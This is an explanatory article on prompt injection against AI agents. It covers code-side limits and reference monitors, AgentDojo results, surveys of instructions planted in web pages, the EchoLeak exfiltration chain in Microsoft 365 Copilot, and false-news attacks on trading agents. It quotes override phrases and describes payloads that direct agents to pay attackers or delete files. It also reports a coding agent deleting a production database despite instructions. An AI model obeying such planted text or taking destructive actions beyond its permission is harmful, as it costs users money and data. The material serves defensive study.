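# Prompt injection against AI agents and limits enforced in code outside the model

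## How an agent reads instructions, data and limits

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that reaches the model, and the model follows them even though neither the developer nor the user gave them. If the model only answers questions, the result is a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a payment service or a broker's order system, so the same attack can forward private email or move money. Developers therefore limit what an agent may do, and it matters a great deal where in the system they place those limits.

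Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee machine. The loop runs as follows.

1. Ordinary software assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. At the start this consists of the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model produces an output. This is either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments: open this page, pay this amount to this account.
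3. The software carries out the call. The model has no connection of its own to the shop or the bank.
4. The software appends the result, say the full text of a product page, to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

The loop stops when the model writes a final answer without another tool call. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment for agents that work this way. The documentation of every tool goes into the prompt, and each tool's output is returned to the model as formatted text. The product page therefore ends up in the same context as the developer's instructions, so the seller who wrote the page has written part of the agent's input.

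### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Chat systems put markers around the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results, and those markers affect the model's internal activations. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of four open-weight models and recovered the labelled source of a passage with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers, so the classifiers were detecting formatting. The experiments do not establish that the models' tool calls depend on that formatting. Formatting also cannot show that content is trustworthy. If a web page contains a notice that claims to come from the system administrator, the model cannot verify that claim from the text.

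Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent and that, because a model only predicts the next token, there may never be a complete fix.

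A lab can train a model to ignore orders in tool results nearly every time, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will always ignore them. It relies on a learned tendency, which can shift with circumstances unrelated to who is entitled to give orders. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical planted text in different places. The agents followed it far more often when it arrived as an error message in response to their own action than when it was in a stored file.

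The first reports of prompt injection, in 2022, concerned the *direct* form, in which a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May of that year, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't use the application but plants text in material that the model will later retrieve. The text might be on a web page that a search later returns, or in an email to a victim whose assistant processes the inbox. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. The indirect form is more worrying for agents because it lets a stranger use somebody else's accounts.

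### Four places for a limit

A developer who wants the shopping agent to stay under £200 can add one sentence to the system prompt stating the cap. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developer asks the model to comply and has no other safeguard if it doesn't. In Baracaldo's leading example, which involved no attacker, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings did little against their attack, while explicit prohibitions suppressed much of it but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

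The limit can also be trained into the model's weights. *NOMOS* (2026) summarises the main methods, including the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank system instructions above third-party text, and SecAlign, which uses preference optimisation to make the model favour the authorised task over an injected one. Developers wouldn't retrain a model for one customer's £200 cap, so in practice they still have to state the cap in the prompt, and training makes the model more likely to respect it.

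A detector is a classifier or second model that flags apparent attacks in incoming text or in the actions an agent proposes. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself, since an attack that fools the agent may well fool the guard too.

Prompts, training and detectors are *model-side defences*: each relies on a model's judgement about text, and the attacker wrote some of that text.

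The remaining place for a limit is ordinary code between the model and its tools. The model writes a tool call, and the code checks it against a rule and either allows or blocks it. If the rule is fixed, the same call gets the same result whatever the context contains. Baracaldo borrows a two-part design from access control, in which an enforcement point intercepts the request and a decision point looks up the rules and returns a decision. Developers can then change the rules without rewriting the application.

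Code outside the model can enforce a rule only if someone can state it exactly, as they can with a spending cap. There is no deterministic test for flattery or for hateful speech in general, and Baracaldo accepts model-based enforcement for those. *From Alignment to Access Control* objects to developers leaving concrete rules in a prompt when a hard check was available.

### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

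Operating-system designers call code in this position a *reference monitor*. It checks every access to a protected resource, resists tampering by the programs it checks, and is simple enough for someone to verify. Agent researchers have adopted the idea largely unchanged. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) runs on the host machine and intercepts every event in both directions. *Agenra* (2026) runs its checks in a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, and aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. *ConfGuard* (2026) groups CaMeL, a design that sets the agent's program before any untrusted text arrives, with reference monitors. A monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, as *Agenra* acknowledges.

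The *confused deputy* problem describes what goes wrong without such a check, and some of what can still go wrong with one. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Norm Hardy's classic 1988 example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected system directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file in that directory as the file for debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission on the user's behalf.

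*Proof-of-Continuity* also gives a definition. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), an object and a right over it, and let Priv(X) be the privileges that X holds. A requester U and a deputy D produce a confused deputy when

- (o, r) is not in Priv(U),
- (o, r) is in Priv(D),
- U sends D a request, and
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence.

Let U be the author of a product page, D the shopping agent, and (o, r) the right to pay from the user's bank account. If the agent follows the author's instruction to pay, all the conditions hold, and the page is the request.

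The agent case is harder than the compiler case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the differences: the deputy's decision depends on its prompt and is probabilistic, authority passes along a chain of people, services and sub-agents, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call. In its example, an agent that should only summarise invoices encounters a planted request in an email and passes it to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that an email started the payment. David C goes further and calls language models inherently confusable deputies. A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler, but David C thinks designers can only reduce the risk with a language model and limit the damage, preferably with safeguards that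 do not involve a model.

Leong's experiments give a rough idea of what a monitor can prevent. In 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside the scope of the agent's access token was deleted. The checks stopped 83 attempts to delete files outside that scope, including 34 that used file-system links to disguise the target and would have passed a naive comparison of path names. Leong rightly presents this as a test that deterministic code works as written, and 750 of the trials ended before any model call. Leong has released no code or data. Of the 42 trials in which a deputy held a valid token, 31 ended in deletions inside the permitted scope, which the monitor had no rule against. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem more generally, noting that an action can stay within every granted permission and still be wrong for the agent's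 purpose.

### Overriding, editing and reading a limit

People often say that a limit is "outside the agent's control" and run together properties that can come apart.

An agent *cannot override* a limit if none of its outputs can make the tool violate the limit. It *cannot edit* the limit if none of its outputs can change it. It *cannot read* the limit if the limit's value never enters its context and no tool returns that value.

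An agent usually cannot edit a payment cap in its system prompt, because the surrounding software supplies the same prompt on every pass. It can still read the cap and override it by writing a payment call for a larger sum. If the payment code instead reads the cap from a settings file, the agent cannot override it, because the code enforces whatever number the file contains. But if the agent has a tool that writes files in that folder, it can edit the file to raise the cap. *Agenra* therefore requires that both the monitor and the path by which calls reach the tools be protected from modification.

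An agent's model can also edit its limits more subtly, by writing the rules that code then enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) points out that several published systems work this way. One of these, Progent, prompts the model for a policy at the start of a task and for updates after each call. Even if the code enforces the policy flawlessly, its value depends on what the model wrote.

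Secrecy is the weakest of these properties and the hardest to keep. *Kairos* holds some actions back before deciding on them, and the monitor must report a refusal to the agent, or the agent would carry on as though the action had taken place. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) shows that refusals themselves reveal information. With a spending cap, every refused or accepted amount narrows the range of possible caps. A developer may also want the agent to know the cap, so that it does not spend an hour comparing machines it cannot buy. A limit still holds if the agent can read it but cannot override or edit it.

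### A £200 cap and a £900 demand

In the coffee machine example, the developer has set a cap of £200, and the agent has opened a page that lists a suitable machine at £180. The seller has planted an instruction on the page to pay £900 for the order.

When the cap is in the system prompt, the planted text enters the same context. The two conflict about the amount, and the model's next output depends on how it resolves the conflict. A well-trained model will probably keep to £200 on most runs, but when it does not, it writes a payment call for £900. The payment software receives a well-formed call from an authorised agent and pays, because no software after the model has a record of the cap.

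When the payment code enforces the cap, the run is identical up to the same point, and the page may still mislead the model completely. The model writes the call for £900, but the code compares that amount with the £200 cap and returns a refusal, so the bank never receives a request. The model can try again with a long justification or a claim that a manager has approved the sum, but the code checks only the amount. The refusal goes into the context, and the agent can then report the problem or look for another machine.

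The second run depends on the payment code being the only route to the money. If the agent can also fill in a checkout form in a browser that has the user's card saved, that purchase bypasses the check. The cap must also apply to the total, since five payments of £180 would each pass a per-payment rule but add up to £900. A running total needs a rule for failed payments, and *Agenra* cautiously counts every permitted attempt against the quota, even when its outcome is unknown. Even so, a single payment of £180 to the attacker's own account passes, because the rule limits amounts and no rule restricts recipients. The cap also blocks the purchase when the user really does want a £900 machine.

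### Measuring attacks and useful work

That last refusal is a drawback, and studies of agents measure it together with the attacks. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Utility* is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report it without an attack (*benign utility*) and with one (*utility under attack*).

Most of the studies that report these figures use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It has four suites of simulated applications: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and injection tasks, the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite and plants the attacker's text in data the agent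 will fetch for the user's task. Ordinary functions then check the state of the simulated applications to determine whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.2, which Xu and colleagues use, has the same 97 tasks but 949 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the breakdown for version 1.2.1, which has the same total.

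| Suite | User tasks | Pairs, first version | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 629 | 949 |

All the added pairs are in Workspace, which now supplies 59% of the total. Banking, the suite most similar to the coffee machine example, supplies 15%, so an attack rate pooled across suites mostly reflects results on office tasks.

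Xu and colleagues use different denominators for their measures, computing benign utility over the 97 tasks, utility under attack over all 949 pairs, and attack success over only 929. In the other 20 pairs, the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the agent's final answer, which requires no tool call, so a check on tool calls can't stop it. Papers also differ in how they score tasks under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved only if the attack had no side effects. The measures in *SecOPD* are not mutually exclusive, so an agent can finish both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

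Attack success and benign utility need to be read together, because an agent that does almost nothing will also carry out almost no attacks. Xu and colleagues flag results where a perfect security score comes from inaction. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2024, when more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even after following the injection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) put an authorisation check in front of two current models on a small sample of the Banking suite, with 20 pairs per condition. The attack never succeeded against either model even without the check, so it had no successful attacks to prevent. But the check blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and benign utility fell from 100% to 80%.

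*SecOPD*, *aiAuthZ* and the main experiment in *CapLite* use the same ready-made AgentDojo attack, a template that presents the attacker's task as important. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, warned that it is extremely easy to build a fragile defence that stops one specific attack, and they designed the benchmark so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. An attack success rate of zero on this template is therefore weak evidence for a defence that relies on a model's judgement, and for a check in code it is mainly evidence that the programmers implemented the rule they intended.

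## Instructions planted in web pages

Researchers wrote the injections in AgentDojo and also built the inbox and bank account under attack. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint described instructions for AI systems that other people had planted on real websites. Google searched an archive of the public web, and Forcepoint collected examples from live sites. A few of the instructions they found would do serious damage if an agent followed them, but neither company documented an agent that did.

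### What the surveys found

Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages every month. A plain search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used pattern matching to pick out candidate pages, then used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page. Human reviewers checked the results.

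Much of what remained was fairly harmless. One site owner had hidden an instruction for AI assistants to change their tone, and another wanted AI summaries to include extra context for readers. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google labels only attempts to steal or destroy data as malicious. The attempted thefts were few and crude, and the example Google shows is a site author's experiment. The attempts to destroy data include commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thinks are unlikely to work.

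The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This shows little beyond growing interest, because Google published the percentage without page counts, and the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing counts for an earlier date. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one address in 124,000. Site operators had written 81% of the instructions into their own sites. Another 18% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, like the seller's in the coffee machine example, and 2% were in visitors' comments.

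Targeted searches with two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by apparent purpose, and one instruction can count under several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
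| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all of the disruptive instructions are requests for garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Only 157 instructions contain commands that would delete files or database tables or do similar damage. The scheme has no category for payments.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a much smaller study from Forcepoint, describes ten pages that triggered alerts on phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Two of the planted texts are requests for money, one through PayPal and one through a Stripe donation link. Another is a request for a secret API key, one contains a command to delete a directory, and one directs the agent to a site's administration page. Of the five milder texts, two are meant to make the AI system refuse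 to respond, one sends users to its author's site, one promotes its author by name, and one is a stock text that Sewani suspects is a probe for vulnerable systems. Sewani doesn't say how many pages were searched, so the examples show that such text exists but not how common it is.

All of these methods miss some planted instructions. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Google has left social media for a separate study. Phrase searches miss unusual wording and, in the work by Khodayari and colleagues, text in other languages or inside images. A site can also show the instruction only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound, and they cite Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes obfuscated injections from Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring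 data.

### How a page hides text from people

A browser uses a page's source text and style rules to draw the picture a person sees. An agent's software often gives the model the source, or text extracted from it. Anything the browser doesn't draw, or draws where nobody will notice it, can therefore still enter the agent's context.

Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 87% were invisible to human visitors. About 70% of the total were in places that a browser never displays, such as source comments, metadata for search engines, and HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page. People who put instructions in the body of the page mostly hid them with styling, by matching the text colour to the background, shrinking the letters to almost nothing, or placing the text outside the window or underneath another element.

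Whether such text reaches the model also depends on the agent's software. Roughly half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, and a model reads those only if the software passes them on. An agent that works from screenshots won't see white text on a white background. Software that strips a page down to plain text removes the evidence that a paragraph was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues tested this by giving 13 models pages with 100 different planted instructions and asking for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. Some models failed outright on long HTML pages, which lowered the HTML rate, but the rate was also 1.1% on a compact snapshot of the rendered page, where such failures were much rarer. The models had no tools in this test, so the rates don't apply to agents that can act.

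Agent software could discard any page content that a person wouldn't see, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. Checking for hidden content would catch most of the instructions they found, but not the deletion command in Forcepoint's collection, which was visible on the page.

### What the $5,000 transfer needs

The most alarming of Forcepoint's examples sits in a comment in the page source. It contains a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the payment. Sewani takes this level of detail as a sign that the author wanted immediate payment and wasn't merely testing. For the money to move, all of the following must hold:

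1. An agent opens the page, and its software passes the comment to the model.
2. The model obeys the comment instead of carrying on with the user's task.
3. The agent holds payment credentials, such as a browser session logged in to PayPal, and can use them.
4. No code checks the payee or the amount before the payment goes through.

A limit in code removes the fourth condition. The £200 cap from the coffee machine example would block the transfer because of its size, and a list of approved payees would block it whatever the amount. A developer can often remove the third condition too, since an agent that only summarises pages doesn't need a payment account. Sewani likewise says that risk grows with what the agent is allowed to do.

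Training, prompts and detectors act on the second condition by making obedience rarer, but they don't rule it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 agents meet every other condition and one in a thousand obeys. The author of the page collects 100 payments of $5,000, or $500,000. If better training cuts obedience to one in ten thousand, the author still collects $50,000. Nobody has measured how many agents meet the other conditions, but a payee check that covers every payment route reduces the total to zero however many agents obey.

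This payload directs the agent to click through PayPal's own web pages. Like the checkout form in the coffee machine example, this route bypasses a check inside a dedicated payment tool. The developer has to keep the logged-in session out of the agent's browser or put the check somewhere that browser payments also pass through.

### Attempts and losses

Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but gives no evidence of a payment, a deleted directory or a stolen key. Some of the ten may not be serious attempts. The text that promotes a site's author also tells the AI system to keep repeating the word "cows", and one of the refusal texts offers a poem about corn instead. The page that asks for an API key also mentions a "flag", the term for the string that contestants must find in hacking competitions, so it may be part of a puzzle. A count of planted pages is evidence of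 what their authors wanted or found funny, but it is weak evidence of harm.

The surveys also found little sign of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two April reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani infers "organized tooling" from wording that recurs across domains, but this is weak evidence because people copy well-known phrases from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions they collected, and still concluded that their data do not show coordination. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which would not make money for a criminal.

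A better candidate for a campaign appeared in July 2026, when the security company Zscaler reported on two sets of malicious sites. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site in the first set that claims to offer a Python library. Its operator had filled the page with search terms so that it would rank well for developers and their agents. Human visitors were asked to pay for a "developer key". Text placed off screen contained instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars, to the operator's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler traced the operator to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites, which asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

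Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a cryptocurrency payment tool and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. With four of the models, the agent made the payment. This shows that the text can work on an agent with no check on payments, but not that it worked on anyone's real agent. The wallet doesn't provide evidence of that either, since it had received some payments but none for the amount the site requested. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists financial losses among the results. The summary is labeled "AI generated", and its claim of losses goes beyond the evidence that SC Media describes. Incident counts based on such entries will therefore include some attempts as harm.

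Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the operator chose amounts of $1 to $5 partly to stay within typical agent spending limits. The £200 cap would allow a $3 licence fee, so the developer would need a rule on payees to stop it.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell injection tools to each other. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports findings released on 30 July by the security company Proofpoint, which saw sellers on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise tools and services for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions from around $150 a month. This market could quickly make the April picture out of date, because buyers don't need the skill that Google found lacking in most planted text. But the adverts don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

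Bitsight, another security company, tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%, while discussion of AI in general rose by 45%. Because the 67% figure covers all three topics, mentions of injection alone may have grown by more or less.

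Some of the tools Bitsight describes are unrelated to hijacking other people's agents. One seller offers an autonomous hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attack. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

A campaign called FakeGit is a more direct threat to people who run agents. Its operators published about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories that spread malware, and more than 800 of these posed as add-ons for AI agents. A developer who installs one lets the attacker's software onto the machine, so the attacker no longer needs to manipulate a model's behavior. Limits enforced in code on that machine may also fail, because they depend on the software around the model being trustworthy, and malware with enough access can change or bypass them.

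### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Web surveys can't detect attacks sent through private email, and the best-documented flaw in a deployed product allowed that kind of attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal confidential information from it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (official identifier CVE-2025-32711). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

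*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that uses an email to extract confidential details through Copilot. The attacker's email looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The planted instructions lead it to write confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The application displaying the answer fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

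Microsoft had defences at several points on this route. The first, a classifier for injected instructions, was the only one that relied on a model's judgement, and it missed an email worded as a request to a human colleague. Next, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers failed to recognise one way of writing a link. Finally, the application could load images only from a list of approved domains, which blocked a direct request to the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses, so the researchers sent the request through that service.

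The filter and the domain list were enforced in code, so no wording in the email could have changed their rules, but the rules had gaps. EchoLeak also shows why developers have to look beyond tool calls. Copilot didn't need to send an email or call an outside service to leak the data. The data left the company when ordinary software displayed an answer, and a monitor that inspected only the model's tool calls would have had nothing to block at that point.

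Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June. Its demonstrated theft worked on the live product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes include stripping the relevant kinds of links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on external messages in certain contexts. These options prevent a stranger's email from steering the answer, but they also make Copilot overlook customers' emails that the employee needs.

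## False reports in a trading agent's news feed

In a *false-data attack*, an attacker plants a false statement in an agent's context and the agent acts on it. The planted text doesn't have to include an instruction. Trading agents are an obvious target because their developers build them to react to news.

Planted news moved markets long before language models existed. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Older prediction software was also easy to mislead. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how researchers tricked stock-prediction models by quoting an influencer's tweet with a word or two changed.

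The hoax needed a trusted account. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested whether an ordinary public account is enough when the reader is an AI agent that places its own orders. Retail investors can already use such agents. Robinhood, for example, lets customers connect third-party agents that trade stocks for them.

### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in this test can only post on a site such as X or Reddit. They don't know the agent's model or prompt, can't break into its software or a news outlet, and have no money to trade with. Wang and Saxena assume that the agent's news software picks up the post, so they don't measure how often that would happen.

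The agent is about 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. For each decision, the prompt contains a trend-following rule, the stock's price and technical indicators, the agent's current position, its cash and news. The model returns buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take profits or cut losses. Because the model sets the stop-loss price, the stop-loss is not an independent limit on what the agent can lose.

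Wang and Saxena first ran the agent on each of 15 US stocks without an attack and recorded its decision d₀, meaning the action and the number of shares. They then added planted text, ran the agent R times and compared each new decision dᵣ with d₀:

attack success rate = (number of runs in which dᵣ ≠ d₀) / R

In the main test R was 10, and the whole study included about 10,000 decisions. The attack runs used a setting that makes the model's output slightly random, so Wang and Saxena also made 150 runs with that setting and no attack. The decision never changed in those runs, which rules out randomness as the explanation for the results.

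Any change in the agent's decision counts as a success, including one that the attacker didn't want. This is a looser standard than AgentDojo's, where the attacker must reach a specific goal, so the rates aren't directly comparable. In 990 runs with imitation news events, such as a takeover rumour or an earnings miss, the planted text changed 543 decisions, 474 of them (87%) in the direction the text implied. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news.

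### Why false reports beat instructions

Text in the style of a prompt injection, such as a claim of authority or an order to drop the trading rules, changed 14% of decisions. Fabricated information changed 62%. Wang and Saxena used five kinds:

| Planted information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false breaking report | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
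| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about market sentiment | 51% |

The headline ratio is therefore about 4.5 to 1. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to make the agent misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Without that kind, the instructions changed 16% of decisions and the ratio falls to 3.8 to 1. Wang and Saxena treat this lower ratio as the conservative figure.

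Two of the false reports, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Neither named a company, and adding the stock's ticker symbol left the share of decisions changed at 100%. In a separate test, reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The agent therefore considered which company a report was about, but it had no way to check whether the report was true.

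The proposed explanation is that a false report can lead the agent to do what the attacker wants while following all its rules. An order to ignore the trading policy conflicts with the system prompt, which the model usually follows. A false report of an arrest is the kind of input the policy is meant to handle, so the agent can act on it without breaking a rule. Training in the instruction hierarchy doesn't help here, because the report contains no instruction for the model to rank.

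This explanation is convincing, although the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the instructions and the false reports differ in many other ways. Wang and Saxena also wrote both in advance without tuning them, so a stronger injection might do much better than 14%. The categories overlap too, since the one-sided evidence comes with a request to consider only that evidence, which is partly an instruction. Still, the plainest factual claims were the most effective, as the explanation predicts.

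### Wording and the agent's position

The same false claim could succeed or fail depending on how it was written. Wang and Saxena took the arrest report, which had a 100% success rate, and removed either its source (a mention of federal investigators, for example) or its signs of urgency. Either edit cut the success rate to zero, though the report still claimed an arrest. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced success by 60 to 80%. The drop to zero comes from one report on one stock, with five runs per version, so it needs repeating on a larger scale before anyone relies on it.

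Success also depended on what the agent was about to do. The fake indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held off trading, but only 12% when it would have bought. This is probably because the prompt also contains the real indicators, which already supported the planned purchases. The false breaking reports worked in both situations and reversed every planned purchase. However, each stock had only one decision made without an attack, so this comparison is between ten stocks and another five, and other differences between the companies may contribute.

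If the agent already owned the stock, no attack registered, because the unattacked agent was about to sell and a bad report that also leads to a sale counts as no change. This result therefore isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attacks.

On three stocks, Wang and Saxena placed one false report among up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision. The other headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the report.

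Attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average when the prompt told the agent to trade only when highly confident, compared with 70% under an aggressive setting. The cautious setting stopped every attack on three stocks where the agent had no trade planned, but attacks still worked 70% of the time on two stocks it planned to buy.

### Stronger models

Wang and Saxena chose GPT-4o-mini because speed matters in news-driven trading and a retail user who checks many stocks a day needs cheap model calls. They also tested five of their strongest attacks on two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs per combination.

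| Planted information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False breaking reports (two) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The fake panel had no effect on GPT-4o, perhaps because the model compared it with the real indicators in its context. It had no information that contradicted a false report of an arrest. GPT-5 ignored the false breaking reports on two stocks where it had no position, but they changed between a third and all of its decisions on the three stocks where it was already betting on a rise. It was also more vulnerable to the fake panel than either older model, though that result comes from only 15 runs, with one fake panel and five stocks.

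In all these tests, the planted text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no real attacker would add. Wang and Saxena compared this labelled text with unlabelled text at the top of the feed, using twelve event reports and three stocks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% to 46% and GPT-4o-mini from 34% to 60%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini stayed at around 70%. The label and the position changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A developer who tested Claude only with labelled attacks would have concluded that it was safe. GPT-5's 45% also comes from labelled text, so it may understate how vulnerable the model is.

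The study has no results for the strongest models of late 2026, so its exact percentages will soon be out of date. Models that reason better will probably catch more inconsistencies between a report and the rest of the context, but they can't determine whether an executive was arrested last night if nothing in the context bears on the question.

### From changed decisions to losses

A changed decision doesn't necessarily cost the victim money, because the result depends on how the market moves. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 plus another $10,000 in borrowed money. Under a sustained campaign of good news, each planted item led the agent to put about $16,000 into the stock. The accounts finished an average of $1,309 ahead of the unattacked ones, largely because one stock, Micron, rose sharply. A campaign of bad news cost an average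 of $309. An owner who checked only the balance might not notice that the agent had been hijacked, even if it was taking far more risk than the owner had agreed to.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, found a similar mismatch with Bitcoin. They slightly altered genuine news items, such as by changing a figure or a cause, and kept versions that a detector failed to flag. Their attack changed 26.67% of decisions over 60 trading days, equivalent to 16 out of 60, and the agent's return fell from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival attacks changed fewer decisions, and under all of them the agent earned more than with clean news, with a return of 52.73% in one case.

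The attacker in *AutoRedTrader* had more power than someone who can only post. The software chose new edits based on which earlier ones had worked, and it rewrote the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without the prompt changes, the rate was 23.33%. The rate was lower than Wang and Saxena's, probably because the edits were subtler and a wrong revenue figure gives an agent less reason to trade than an arrest does, but the assets and agents also differed.

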